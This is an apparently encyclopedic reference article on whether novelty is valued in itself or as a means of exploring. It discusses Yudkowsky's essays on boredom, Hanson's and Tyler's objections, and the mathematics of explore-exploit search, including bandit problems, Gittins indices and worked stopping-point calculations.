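# Novelty-Seeking: Valued for Its Own Sake or a Means of Exploring?

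## What does it mean to want novelty for its own sake?

Novelty-seeking is the tendency of people and other animals to look for things that are new to them, such as an unfamiliar dish, a new game, or a theory they don't yet understand. It is useful because an animal that never tries anything new won't discover the better food in the next valley, and a person who never reads anything new will miss ideas that would have helped. Philosophers can also ask whether people want new things only because finding them tends to be useful, or whether they would still want them if it were never useful again.

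In his January 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, held that people want "a steady trickle of mid-level novelty" for its own sake. He thought that evolution first supplied this desire as a way of exploring, and that better ways of exploring exist. His answer combines several claims that need quite different evidence, and separating them requires a few terms.

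### Ends, means and restaurants

A terminal value, or end, is something a person wants for its own sake, even if it leads to nothing else. An instrumental value, or means, is something a person wants only because it helps to get something else. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) draws this distinction using the example of a man whose sister has pneumonia. He wants to give her penicillin because he wants her to live. If he came to believe that penicillin would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it away from her.

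The same essay sets out a minimal decision-maker in which the two kinds of value cannot be confused. It has a list of actions A, a list of outcomes O, a utility function U that gives each outcome a number, and a probability P(O|A) for each outcome given each action. It picks the action with the highest expected utility:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O|A), summed over all outcomes O.

Suppose the sister's survival has a value of 1 and her death a value of 0, and her chance of survival is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. Giving her penicillin then has an expected value of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for not giving it. U assigns value to her survival but not to penicillin, which matters only through P, the beliefs about what leads to what. A change in those beliefs can therefore eliminate an instrumental value without changing any terminal value.

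Choosing a restaurant shows how this applies to novelty. Suppose a visitor to a town knows a Thai restaurant whose dinners she always rates 7 out of 10. A Georgian restaurant opens across the street, and she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she would rate its dinners 9 and a four-in-five chance that she would rate them 5. Going back to the Thai restaurant is exploitation, or using the best option known so far. Trying the Georgian restaurant is exploration, or trying an option whose worth is uncertain. The expected rating of a Georgian dinner is 5.8, which is 1.2 points lower than the Thai dinner she could have tonight. If she is staying for thirty evenings, a one-in-five chance of twenty-nine better dinners easily makes up for that. On her last evening, she has no later dinners to improve, so if she cares only about good dinners, she goes back to the Thai restaurant.

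Suppose instead that she also values novelty for its own sake, so that trying an unfamiliar cuisine is worth 2 extra points to her. This adds a term to her utility function and brings the Georgian dinner to 7.8, so she crosses the street even on the last evening. For most of the month, an observer couldn't have told which kind of visitor she was, because both kinds explore early on. Their behavior differs only once exploring has stopped being useful.

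A person can want the same thing both for itself and as a means to something else. The University of Hong Kong's *Intrinsic values*, a philosophy teaching page, gives the example of someone who wants to own a dog for its own sake and also for company. Lukas Gloor writes in *Means and Ends* (2015) that people easily mistake a means for an end when the two usually occur together. He suggests separating them with a thought experiment. Someone unsure whether they value biodiversity for itself can imagine a rare species of rodent whose disappearance would affect nothing else, and ask whether they would still mind. The example of the last evening in town tests the desire for novelty in the same way. Consulting one's feelings is less reliable because, as Yudkowsky observed, "We should ban guns" and "We should save lives" feel like the same sort of conviction, although most people hold the first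 for the sake of something else.

### Three things called curiosity

The word "curiosity" can cause the same confusion. In *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, Nate Soares, who works on the risks of artificial intelligence, answers people who assume that any machine able to learn must be curious in the way humans are. He separates three meanings of the word. Curiosity can mean something people enjoy and care about for its own sake. It can mean a drive that evolution used to produce certain adaptive behaviour. Or it can mean the behaviour itself: noticing a surprise, paying attention to it until an explanation emerges, and then using the explanation to get things done.

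Soares argues that nobody can infer the enjoyment from the behaviour, and he draws a parallel with survival. A robot can't fetch coffee after a truck has hit it, so a competent coffee-fetching robot will plan its route around trucks. It can do this by working out the consequences, without anything like a fear of death. In the same way, a mind might investigate every surprise it meets because it expects the answers to be useful. It would look curious, but it would stop investigating as soon as the answers no longer mattered to its goals, like the visitor who returns to the Thai restaurant on her last evening.

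Even exploratory behaviour is useful only to some creatures in some environments, according to a comment under Soares's post. The world must contain things the animal could not have evolved to know already, but must not be so unpredictable that learning is useless. The animal must be able to remember what it learns, act on it, and live long enough to gain more than it lost by exploring. Plants don't meet these conditions and are never curious. A general appeal to "the need to explore" therefore cannot explain why humans have the feelings they have.

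### What Yudkowsky meant by boredom

*In Praise of Boredom* is part of Fun Theory, Yudkowsky's series of essays about what would make a very long future worth living in. He named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value. Boredom seems an odd choice because it is unpleasant. It pushes a person away from an activity that no longer offers anything new or worthwhile. Yudkowsky was interested in how selective boredom is.

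Nobody wants to become bored with breathing, even though it repeats the same motions for decades, and nobody should want to become bored with reasoning either. In one thought experiment, someone discovering the laws of physics grows tired of changing her beliefs in response to evidence and decides to believe whatever people post on the message board 4chan, just for a change. But boredom seems right for a person who replays one level of Super Mario Brothers forever.

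He sorted these cases by level. Breathing and cell division are low-level processes, with so few possible variations that repetition is unavoidable, and more interesting activities depend on them. Reasoning is high-level. Its method stays the same but allows an immense range of different thoughts, and it is closely tied to who a person is. Activities and experiences lie in between, and he thought people should look for novelty there, which explains the phrase "mid-level novelty".

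Whether an experience seems novel depends on the level at which it is viewed. Suppose that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, were conscious but could not inspect its own program. Every game would seem different to it, with new opponents and new positions. If it could then see its code, it would find the same position evaluator and sorting routine running at every move of every game. Yudkowsky admitted to a small fear that understanding intelligence might make his own experience seem repetitive in this way. He did not expect this to happen, because a mind can reasonably exempt its own basic workings from boredom, just as people exempt breathing.

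Several readers thought he needed only one exemption, not the two he had given. They argued that people do not tire of pressing the jump button in Mario because jumping is merely a means of reaching the next platform, and that the same goes for breathing and reasoning. This rule is simpler but doesn't quite work, because a clerk's routine is a means to a salary and may still bore him badly. One supporter of the rule partly conceded this, noting that financial work can be repetitive and boring and that people keep doing it for the pay. A task's usefulness explains why people carry on with it, but not whether they find it dull.

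The video game also shows what counts as new. If the pixels of the level changed colour slightly at each attempt, no two attempts would look identical, but the player would still be doing the same thing. According to Yudkowsky, this is because the player learns nothing from the new colours. To a first approximation, something is novel if it contains something learnable that earlier insights do not cover. "Novelty" has that meaning from here on.

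He had worked out the link with learning a month earlier, in *Complex Novelty* (December 2008), where he wrote, "Learning is fun, but it uses up fun." That essay starts from a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a man living as a computer simulation, whose software has made him love woodwork and who has carved 162,329 table legs. Yudkowsky could imagine carving one, if there was something non-obvious to learn from it, but the carver learns nothing new from the last of so many. There is more to learn from a Rubik's Cube. A beginner who solves one may discover the idea of an operator, a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and disturbs little else, and of parity, which explains why some positions are impossible. A second scrambled cube is still hard, but there is less to learn from it, and solving a larger cube, with four squares to an edge instead of three, will probably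 not lead to anything as fundamental again.

On this account, the same object can be novel to one person and stale to another, and a quick learner exhausts a given set of puzzles sooner. Yudkowsky thought the quick learner still gains overall, because each insight makes harder problems solvable. A chimpanzee can't get bored with the deep ideas in a Rubik's Cube because it never reaches them. The problems worth having are neither trivial nor impossible, which is close to what psychologists call intermediate novelty.

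One reader defended the carver by arguing that on the 89,402nd leg he might find something crawling in the wood and have to revise everything he believed about table legs. That seems right, and it fits Yudkowsky's definition well enough. Whether an activity offers novelty depends on whether someone can still learn from it, not on what the activity is called.

Yudkowsky did not claim that human boredom follows this definition. He expected the real emotion to respond to cruder signals, such as predictability, repetition and how much effort a task seems to take, and said he was concerned with how boredom should work in the long run. So the essay both describes a desire that people have and idealizes it. The same difficulty arises when Hanson asks whose boredom the essay is about.

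### The paperclip maximiser

Yudkowsky contrasted humans with an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, to show that exploring does not require boredom. The machine would devote some of its resources to looking for better ways of gathering raw material and making paperclips, and the rest to production. Early on, it would put most of its effort into preparation, since any improvement would apply to all the work still to come. As the search turned up less, the machine would shift resources from searching to production, always using the best method it knew, over and over again.

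Such a machine might well explore harder at the start than any human would. But once a further improvement is worth less than the effort of finding it, the machine has no reason to keep looking. It loses nothing it values by stopping, whereas Yudkowsky thinks a person would lose something. How fast the machine should reduce its search, and whether it should ever stop entirely, are mathematical questions whose answers depend on the kind of world it lives in.

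He made the same contrast with aliens who lack the human kind of boredom. They might devote their whole civilisation to playing the most exciting level of the most exciting game yet found, and leave the search for a better one to machines without feelings. They would not need to try games at random either, because thinking about which games are likely to be good can take fewer resources than playing them.

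Yudkowsky wondered in passing whether older people tolerate repetition better because they have less time left to use a discovery. That possibility counts slightly against his view. If boredom faded in step with the time left to benefit from exploring, it would be acting as a means, like the paperclip machine's search.

### Four separate claims

Yudkowsky's position contains three claims, and readers often hear a fourth in it.

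- The psychological claim: people want novelty as an end.
- The evolutionary claim: evolution installed the desire because exploring paid.
- The efficiency claim: the desire is not the most efficient way to explore.
- The value claim: novelty is good in itself, so that a life containing it is better for that reason.

Each of these claims could be true while the other three were false. In the case of the psychological claim, people might want new things for their own sake only as a by-product of having large brains, even if exploring never helped their ancestors. The desire might happen to make them explore exactly when an ideal planner would, and satisfying it might be worth no more than satisfying a taste for salt.

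The evolutionary claim could be true without the others if natural selection had favoured wanting new things when, and only when, they promise some gain. People would then want novelty as a means. Even if this habit worked perfectly, it would not make novelty good.

Someone can want novelty as a means to something else and still explore inefficiently. Shoppers might learn from advertisements that new products are usually better, for example, and so buy every one that comes out. They want novelty for the sake of better products, and their desire didn't come from evolution, but they explore badly. One can accept all this without accepting that new products are valuable because they are new.

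The claim that novelty is valuable for its own sake doesn't require anyone to want it for its own sake. People in some community might learn from their parents to try new things only when doing so is useful, and might judge when that is as well as any planner could. A critic could still hold that more variety would make their lives better, whether or not they missed it.

People most often confuse the psychological claim with the value claim, because "terminal value" can mean either what somebody ultimately wants or what is worth wanting. Some people want revenge for its own sake, for example, yet it may be worth nothing. Yudkowsky's essay encourages this confusion by treating boredom both as a fact about human motives and as something without which the future would lose most of its worth. But he called the aliens' endless game boring from the human point of view, and he warned readers against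 treating human values as universal. His position is therefore weaker than the claim that novelty is good regardless of what anyone wants.

Evolutionary and psychological claims about desire are also easy to confuse. In evolutionary terms, every evolved desire served reproduction, including the desire for friendship and the dislike of pain, but it does not follow that people want friends in order to reproduce. Yudkowsky gives the example of sex with birth control, which people still enjoy even though it no longer serves reproduction. Explaining why a desire evolved therefore cannot settle whether a person wants something as an end or as a means.

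Inefficient exploring also doesn't prove that people want novelty as an end. We would expect it if they did: the visitor with a taste for new cuisines gives up a better dinner on her last evening. But a bounded agent, one with too little memory, knowledge or computing power to work out the best policy, may also explore badly while caring only about results. It may be following a rough rule such as "try something different now and then", which works well overall but fails on last evenings.

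### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson doubted the psychological claim. In a comment on the essay (LessWrong, *All of Robin_Hanson2's Comments + Replies*), he asked whether Yudkowsky had described the human concept of boredom or merely his own. He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning with the same approach year after year, as long as they keep getting pay, status and sex. When they do want novelty, he wrote, they want it as a sign of status, such as a new car each year or a promotion every two years, and they neither expect nor want to learn anything from it.

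One objection is that many people want little novelty. The other is that those who pursue it do so as a means to status. If that is right, it also damages the evolutionary claim, since the desire would owe more to display than to exploring. In another comment, Hanson complained more broadly that Yudkowsky's intuitions about desirable futures differ greatly from other people's and that Yudkowsky had stated them without arguing for them.

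Yudkowsky replied by asking whether these people eat the same foods every day, drive to the same places, buy the same things whenever they shop, and watch the same film each time they go to the cinema. He said Hanson was standing so far back that their lives looked "mostly 'the same'" to him. Yudkowsky doubted that, seen close up, they play one level of one game every time they sit down at the computer. Another reader returned to the point about learning, arguing that players enjoy a game when their brains have learned something, even if they would never call it learning, and that a footballer practising his kicks is learning in that sense.

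The reply answers part of the objection. A career that an economist can sum up in one line may contain a lot of variety, and hardly anyone lives like the player stuck on one level. But Yudkowsky needed to show that people want novelty for its own sake, and his questions show only that they vary what they do.

It is easy to have variety without novelty. A man who rotates among ten dishes he has known since childhood eats something different every evening and learns nothing. He may do it because yesterday's dish has temporarily lost its appeal. One reader remarked that interest in things made boring by repetition returns over time, and gave strawberries as an example. By Yudkowsky's standard of the recoloured pixels, a different sandwich filling may not be novel at all.

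Any two days differ if examined closely enough. If Yudkowsky's defenders may always appeal to finer detail, nobody could ever be a counterexample, and the claim that people want novelty tells us nothing about them. One reader who watches *King Kong* repeatedly said that he notices something new each time. Another replied that if "novelty" covers watching the same film over and over, the discussion may need a different word. To make the claim testable, the defenders would have to say in advance what a person could still learn from an activity, and then check whether the person's interest depends on how much is left to learn.

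The exchange leaves Hanson's second objection unanswered. People may buy a new car to impress the neighbours, and the fact that they also vary their lunches doesn't show otherwise. But Hanson offered no evidence beyond a sketch of a familiar type of person. People also differ. One reader contrasted those who can enjoy playing the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times with those who must have the latest Final Fantasy. Even a sound argument that humans want novelty as an end would leave open how many of them do, and how much of it they want.

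Varied lunches meet none of the conditions needed to decide between the two men. People would have to choose in private, with no later use for what they learn, and after the familiar option has had time to regain its appeal.

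## How would an ideal agent explore a world that stays the same?

Yudkowsky's paperclip machine searches hard at first and then less and less, but he gave no calculation to show that an ideal agent would do this. Statisticians and economists have been calculating such search schedules since the 1950s. They usually start from the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and tries to maximize its total payoff.

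The multi-armed bandit problem is named after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, describe a machine with several arms, each with an unknown distribution of rewards. The player learns about an arm only by pulling it. They thought clinical trials were a worthier application. A doctor with several untested treatments and many patients to treat wants to find out which treatment works best, but patients who receive an inferior one in the meantime are worse off.

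To decide whether a trial is worth making, the agent needs to know the value of information, which is how much it expects learning something to improve its later decisions, before subtracting what it gives up to learn it. On the first of the visitor's thirty evenings in town, finding out about the Georgian restaurant is worth 11.6 points (a one-in-five chance of gaining 2 points on each of the twenty-nine later evenings), while trying it lowers her expected score that evening by 1.2 points.

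Some discoveries seem too unpredictable for this sort of calculation. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the companion website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes someone who pokes at an odd patch of dirt for no reason and finds buried treasure. An agent without curiosity could still notice how often poking at odd things has led to something valuable. It could then investigate discoloured ground whenever doing so takes little effort, even if it can't say what it expects to find.

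### A thousand rounds

The following example is this reference's own calculation. An agent has an unlimited supply of options. Each pays a fixed amount per round, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the agent learns that amount when it first tries the option. The agent knows these rules from the start. In every round it either returns to the best option so far, which pays k, or tries a new one. After the current round, m rounds remain.

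A new option pays 0.5 on average, so trying one costs k − 0.5 now. With probability 1 − k the new option beats the old one, and when it does, it is better by (1 − k)/2 on average. The expected improvement is therefore (1 − k)²/2 per round, and the agent can enjoy it in all m remaining rounds. The trial is worth making if

m(1 − k)²/2 > k − 0.5.

Suppose the agent has an option that pays 0.9 and 1,000 rounds to go. A trial costs 0.4 and is worth 5, so it should explore. With only 10 rounds to go, the same trial is worth 0.05 and the agent should stay where it is. Setting the two sides equal and solving for k gives the stopping point:

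k* = 1 − 1/(1 + √(m + 1)).

| Rounds left after this one | Stop exploring once the best option pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.586 |
| 10 | 0.768 |
| 100 | 0.910 |
| 1,000 | 0.969 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 |

This compares one more trial with none, but the agent might be planning several. Its best find never gets worse, and the stopping point falls as the rounds run out, so once the best find is above the stopping point, it stays above it. The last trial in any series the agent planned from then on would be expected to lose more than it gained, so the agent would do better to drop it. The same reasoning then applies to the trial before it, and so on until none are left.

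The agent also gains nothing by delaying exploration. Suppose it plans to take k in this round and try something new in the next. If it swaps the two, the trial's expected immediate reward stays the same, but a good find can now improve m rounds instead of m − 1. The swap adds (1 − k)²/2 to the total reward on average, so an ideal agent does all its exploring at the start.

With 1,000 rounds to go, each new option has a 3.1% chance of exceeding 0.969, so the agent needs about 33 trials on average. This threshold drops slightly during the search, which lowers the true average to about 32. Because of luck, about half of such agents stop within 22 trials, while 4 in 100 are still looking after 100. Across a large group, exploration declines smoothly, although each agent stops abruptly. After stopping, an agent spends the remaining 970 rounds or so on the same option, which pays about 0.985 on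 average.

An agent with a longer future should make more trials but spend a smaller share of its life on them. An agent that lives for 12 rounds makes three or four trials. In a long life, the average number of trials is close to the square root of the number of rounds, so an agent with a million rounds makes about a thousand trials, which take up 0.1% of its life.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent* describes the same pattern on a larger scale. A mind that wants only tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible kind. It would then switch all at once to the best one and eat nothing else until the end of time. In the worked example, an agent with about 10¹⁸ rounds ahead of it would spend that small a share of them exploring.

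The example also shows how much the agent would lose by following Yudkowsky's steady trickle of novelty. Suppose it kept trying something new every tenth round after finding its favourite. It would make about 97 extra trials and lose a little under half a point on each, or roughly 47 points in all. Better finds would win back four or five. Without the extra trials, it would have earned about 955 points after finding its favourite, so the trickle reduces that score by between 4 and 5 per cent. The efficiency claim is correct in this world, though the waste is modest.

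Yudkowsky also wrote in *In Praise of Boredom* that, without a preference for novelty, exploratory attempts will usually have less expected value than the best policy already found. That is true of the immediate payoff, which each trial lowers on average once k is above 0.5. But over all the remaining rounds, trying something new has the higher expected value until k reaches the stopping point. Otherwise the agent would stop after two or three trials instead of thirty.

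### Patience and unfamiliar worlds

Evenly spread payoffs make the algebra easy, but the agent would follow the same kind of rule with other distributions. Kohn and Shavell (1974) proved in *The Theory of Search* that, under very general conditions, an ideal searcher continues while its best find is below a certain level, the "switchpoint", and stops once it has something better. They included goods that people can judge only by consuming them, such as restaurant meals, where searching sometimes means eating a bad dinner. At the switchpoint, the expected loss from one more trial equals the expected later gain.

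Their searcher has no final round, and it discounts payoffs, giving them less weight the later they come. With a discount rate of 0.1% per round, their equation gives a stopping point of 0.969, the same as with 1,000 remaining rounds in the worked example. The stopping point now stays constant because the searcher always has an endless future ahead. A more impatient searcher accepts a lower payoff, and so does one that dislikes risk. As impatience grows without limit, the stopping point falls to the average payoff of a new option, here 0.5.

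Kohn and Shavell also considered a searcher that doesn't know the distribution of payoffs. It has an extra reason to continue, because each trial also reveals something about the options it hasn't tried. It can search further if those options look good, and if they look bad it loses little, because it can always return to its best find. Its switchpoint is therefore at least as high as that of a searcher that expects the same from the next trial but believes it already knows the distribution.

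An ideal agent can have reason to stop exploring after a poor result but continue after a better one. Suppose an agent knows that either every option is worth 1, or nearly every option is worth 3 and one in ten thousand is worth 2. If its first option is worth 1, it stops, because nothing better exists. If its first option is worth 2, it continues, because the next will almost certainly be worth 3. A rule of exploring only when things go badly would fail here.

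### Options that differ

In the worked example, all the untried options look alike, so the agent only has to decide whether to try another. When the options differ, it must also decide which to try, and looking one step ahead is no longer good enough. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) shows this with boxes that cost 1 each to open. The agent already has a prize of 10 and can keep only one prize in the end. Box 1 has a one-in-two chance of containing 14, and Box 2 has a one-in-five chance of containing 18. Otherwise, they are empty.

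If the agent could open only one more box, it should choose box 1, which offers an expected gain of 1 after the fee, compared with 0.6 for box 2. If it can open both, it should start with box 2, which yields 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for starting with box 1 and trying box 2 only after a failure. Box 2 isn't worth its fee once the agent has won 14, so an agent that starts with box 1 gives up its chance at the 18 half the time.

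The economist Martin Weitzman proved that a simple rule solves this box problem, and the statistician John Gittins proved that a rule of the same kind solves a much wider class of problems. For each box, the agent works out the smallest prize it would need to have already for opening that box to be pointless. This number, called the Gittins index, is 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2. The agent should always take the option with the highest index, where the index of an opened box is the value of its prize. Scully and Terenin repeat a story that an eminent mathematician, when told that someone had solved the bandit problem, replied that it wasn't the sort of problem that could be solved.

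In a bandit problem, an option's index is the steady payoff at which the agent would be indifferent between accepting that payoff for good and trying the uncertain option first. In the worked example, an untried option has an average payoff of 0.5 but an index of 0.969 at a discount rate of 0.1%. The difference comes entirely from what the agent might learn. *Gittins Allocation Indices*, part of a survey of machine learning methods, describes published tables that give an option's index based on how many times the agent has tried it and how many times it has paid off.

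The rule is exactly optimal only under strict conditions. The agent can use only one option at a time, and the others must stay unchanged. Learning about one option must give it no information about the rest. In a bandit problem, though not in the box problem, the agent must also discount future payoffs at a constant rate. Scully and Terenin quote another researcher who calls this setting the "miraculous case". In more complicated problems, the index often works well but is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

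### Settling on the wrong option

So far, one trial has been enough to reveal an option's payoff. If payoffs vary by chance, an agent can follow the best possible policy and still end up permanently mistaken. Rothschild (1974) proved this in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* for a shop that doesn't know how its customers respond to prices. A shop choosing between two prices faces a two-armed bandit problem, and the owner has to experiment to find out which price earns more.

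Suppose the better price would attract 70% of customers. The chance that the first three customers to see it all refuse is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If three refusals are enough to make owners give up on that price, 2.7% of them will abandon it after the first three customers. They will never discover their mistake if sales at the other price reveal nothing about the better one. A more patient owner would wait for a longer run of refusals, which makes the mistake rarer but doesn't rule it out.

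The owner has good reason to stop testing the abandoned price. An owner who discounts the future can gain only a limited amount from discovering that it was better. Each refusal makes that discovery less likely, while another test still costs sales. At some point the possible gain no longer justifies the lost sales. The owner's beliefs then stop changing, so another test never becomes worthwhile.

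Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied a much wider class of problems and found that an agent's beliefs settle under general conditions, though not always on the truth. The best policy leads to complete learning in only some of these problems. Customers can also hinder learning by reacting to the experiment. In *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, buyers may turn down a price to influence what the seller believes about them, and the seller often does best to set prices that reveal nothing useful.

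An ideal explorer therefore doesn't have to find the best option, or even keep looking for it. So if people settle into habits and miss better alternatives, that isn't evidence that they explore badly.

### Noisy payoffs without discounting

The result is different if the agent cares about the distant future as much as the present. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Herbert Robbins* (2024) describes a simple rule for two options that Robbins proposed in 1952. The agent uses whichever option has the better average so far, except at certain rounds fixed in advance, when it tries the one it has used less. These rounds become ever rarer. For example, they might be the rounds whose numbers are perfect squares, of which there are 1,000 in the first million. The rounds never run out, so bad luck can't mislead the agent for good, and they become so rare that its average payoff approaches that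 of the better option.

Lai and Robbins later worked out how little exploring an agent can get away with. They measured an agent's regret, the amount by which its earnings fall short of what it would have earned by choosing the best option every time. Their theorem covers any rule that keeps regret growing more slowly than every power of the number of rounds n, whatever the options turn out to pay. Such a rule must try each inferior option at least about

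log n / I

times, where log is the natural logarithm and I measures how quickly the evidence distinguishes that option from the best one. If payoffs vary around their averages in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the averages differ by d, then I = d²/(2σ²). With σ = 1 and d = 0.5, the formula gives about 55 trials of the inferior option in the first thousand rounds and about 110 in the first million. Each tenfold increase in the length of the agent's life adds only about 18 more.

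An option's poor record may be due to bad luck, but the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the agent tries the option more times. The loss from wrongly abandoning the best option grows in proportion to the number of rounds left. An agent with a longer life therefore needs more trials to keep its expected loss small, but the number it needs grows only logarithmically.

Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that achieve this minimum. For each option, the agent estimates the highest average reward that the evidence leaves reasonably plausible. It tries an option again when this optimistic estimate is at least as high as the measured average of the current leader. The estimate gradually rises while an option goes untried, so the agent eventually considers it again. Two years later, Lai's *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* showed that rules of this kind are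 also optimal in the long run for an agent that starts with probabilities for how rewarding each option might be, and that they perform very well in simulations of moderate length.

Rothschild's shopkeeper can stop experimenting for good because distant sales hardly matter to him. Lai and Robbins give every round equal weight and require the rule to succeed whatever the true payoffs are, so the rule can never safely stop testing any option. This comes closer to Yudkowsky's steady trickle of exploration than anything else in a fixed world, but nearly all of the exploring still happens early, and the gaps between later trials keep growing.

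### What the early finish depends on

Yudkowsky's picture of a search that starts strongly and then fades therefore holds up well when the world stays the same, but it depends on the agent knowing a lot to begin with. In the worked example, the agent knows that no option can yield more than 1, which is why it can be so sure at 0.97 that little is left to find. Someone choosing a career or a field of research has no such limit to go by. Even Lai and Robbins, whose agent knows much less, assume that it knows the general form of the payoff distributions.

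The ideal agent is also assumed to have unlimited computing power. The worked example took one line of algebra to solve, but Scully and Terenin note that there is no hope of an exact solution for decision problems in general. An agent with limited computing power has to use an approximate method, and these theorems don't show that such a method would explore early and then stop.

Repetition must not spoil the favourite option either. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* states this condition for its cheesecake eater, whose preferences include no penalty for boredom. If each repetition permanently reduced the pleasure, the agent would eventually have to search again. If the pleasure came back after a rest, the agent could rotate among a few good options it already knew, like the man with his ten familiar dishes.

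Finally, the payoffs must stay fixed. Kohn and Shavell explain that a searcher that has stopped will never want to resume, as long as its beliefs change only when it samples and the payoffs and costs of searching don't depend on the date. They give seasonal goods as an exception. When prices vary over the year, a shopper who was right to stop looking in March may be right to start again in June.

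## When does it pay to keep exploring for ever?

Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of Yudkowsky's essays, thought that the paperclip machine settles down only because of the world Yudkowsky put it in. In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, he equated boredom with its main effect on behaviour, a tendency to avoid repeatedly sampling the same part of a search space. He argued that any agent that efficiently searches a mostly unexplored space will have this tendency, and that the paperclip machine loses it only once it has exhausted its space. Tyler therefore called boredom a universal instrumental value, one that agents with almost any goal would acquire as a means to that goal. For example, a gold-mining machine would never tire of digging holes, but it would get bored with research that led to no gold.

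Yudkowsky replied in a talk, which Tyler reported in July 2011. He agreed that ideal decision-makers would converge on one solution to the problem of exploring and exploiting, but said this solution leads to a future people would find boring and worthless. Tyler complained that Yudkowsky gave little argument for this. He also thought the search would take far longer than Yudkowsky implied, since an agent learning how to spread through a galaxy needs enormous experiments.

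Some of this dispute is about what "boredom" means. In the comments under an announcement of Yudkowsky's paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011), a reader asked Tyler whether his claim was like saying that efficient optimizers feel hunger whenever they need to eat. Tyler answered that he meant only the observable behaviour, such as giving up a repetitive task. A machine could have boredom in that sense and still repeat a profitable action for ever, which a bored human would not. Tyler and Yudkowsky still disagree about whether the search ends.

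### How much is left to find

An agent may stop exploring early even when it has many options left to try. The agent with a thousand rounds in a fixed world had an unlimited supply of options, but it stopped after about 32 trials because no option could give a reward above 1 and it had already found one that came close.

The search lasts much longer if payoffs have no upper limit. In a variant of that example (this reference's own), the chance that a new option pays more than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. A new option then pays 2 on average, and trying one improves on the best find k by an average of 1/k in each of the m remaining rounds. The agent should keep looking while

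m/k > k − 2.

When m is large, the agent stops exploring once it finds a payoff of about √m. But only one in m new options is that good, so finding one takes a large part of the agent's life. On average, the agent spends about 40% of a long life exploring, whether that life lasts ten thousand rounds or ten million.

Tyler was therefore right that some efficient agents would search for a very long time. But even here the search ends, and only about one agent in ten thousand is still searching when a tenth of its life remains. Kohn and Shavell's searcher, which has an endless future but discounts it, also eventually stops for good.

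The mathematician Logan Zoellner rejected the same argument when Yudkowsky made it in a later essay. He appealed to Lévy flights, which are random paths of many short moves and a few very long ones. He wrote that fruit flies and the coast guard both search this way because it is mathematically optimal. He thought that boredom approximates the best algorithm for exploring, and that a superintelligent machine would therefore have a better version of it.

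The evidence for optimality is weaker than he suggested. It goes back to a 1999 model by the physicist Gandhimohan Viswanathan and his colleagues, in which the searcher remembers nothing and can't detect a target until it is close, and the targets are scarce and stay where they are after the searcher finds them. Under these conditions, a particular kind of Lévy flight finds the most targets for the distance travelled. In 2020 Nicolas Levernier and colleagues showed that this result fails in two or more dimensions, where almost any mixture of long and short moves can be best, depending on the details of the model. A coast guard with a forecast of the currents and a record of where it has already looked doesn't need to wander at random anyway. Lévy flights are also ways of moving during a search, so they have no bearing on whether to keep searching after finding the boat.

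Zoellner also suggested that a paperclip maker might face an endless supply of hard mathematical problems. Another reader replied that variety tends to disappear as players approach perfection. Middling players use many strategies, but perfect play in a chess endgame means making the move that a complete database gives. Zoellner conceded that his machine would be much less interesting if some trick let it fill the universe with paperclips at once. Otherwise, he thought, it would have to stay intelligent as long as it shared the universe with rivals. This argument about rivals is better than the one about Lévy flights, because rivals can change the world after the machine has finished exploring it.

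### A world that changes

Another of Yudkowsky's readers had similarly argued that, in evolution, intelligent competitors keep changing one another's surroundings, so a mind that stops learning falls behind. The effect of change on exploration is easy to calculate in a simple example, again devised for this reference.

The agent and options are the same as in the fixed world, but after each round there is a probability h that all the payoffs change to new random values. The agent knows h and notices each change. The rounds never end, and the agent tries to maximize its average payoff.

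A change makes everything the agent has learned about particular options useless, and nothing the agent does can hasten or delay the next one. It can therefore plan for each stretch between changes separately. After the current round, it can expect to use a new find for another (1 − h)/h rounds on average. This number takes the place of m in the fixed world, so if the best option so far pays k, a trial is worth making when

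((1 − h)/h) × (1 − k)²/2 > k − 0.5.

The fixed-world stopping point was 1 − 1/(1 + √(m + 1)). Since m + 1 is now 1/h, this simplifies to

k* = 1/(1 + √h).

The stopping point no longer falls with time, because the next change is always equally far away on average.

The share of rounds that the agent spends exploring, s, follows from how often it switches between exploring and exploiting. An exploring agent settles down if its new option beats k* and no change follows. The probability of this is (1 − k*)(1 − h), which works out as √h(1 − √h). A settled agent goes back to exploring when the payoffs change, which has probability h. Over a long life, switches in the two directions must balance:

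s × √h(1 − √h) = (1 − s) × h.

The solution is s = √h.

| Chance of a change in each round | Average rounds between changes | Stop exploring once an option pays | Share of all rounds spent exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.667 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.909 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.990 | 1% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 0.1% |

With h = 0.01, an agent that cares only about its payoff spends a tenth of its time trying new things for ever. It earns 0.909 a round on average, while an agent that kept the same option through every change would earn 0.5. Yudkowsky's efficiency claim therefore depends on whether the world changes. Exploring 10% of the time for ever is optimal here, but it would be wasteful if nothing changed.

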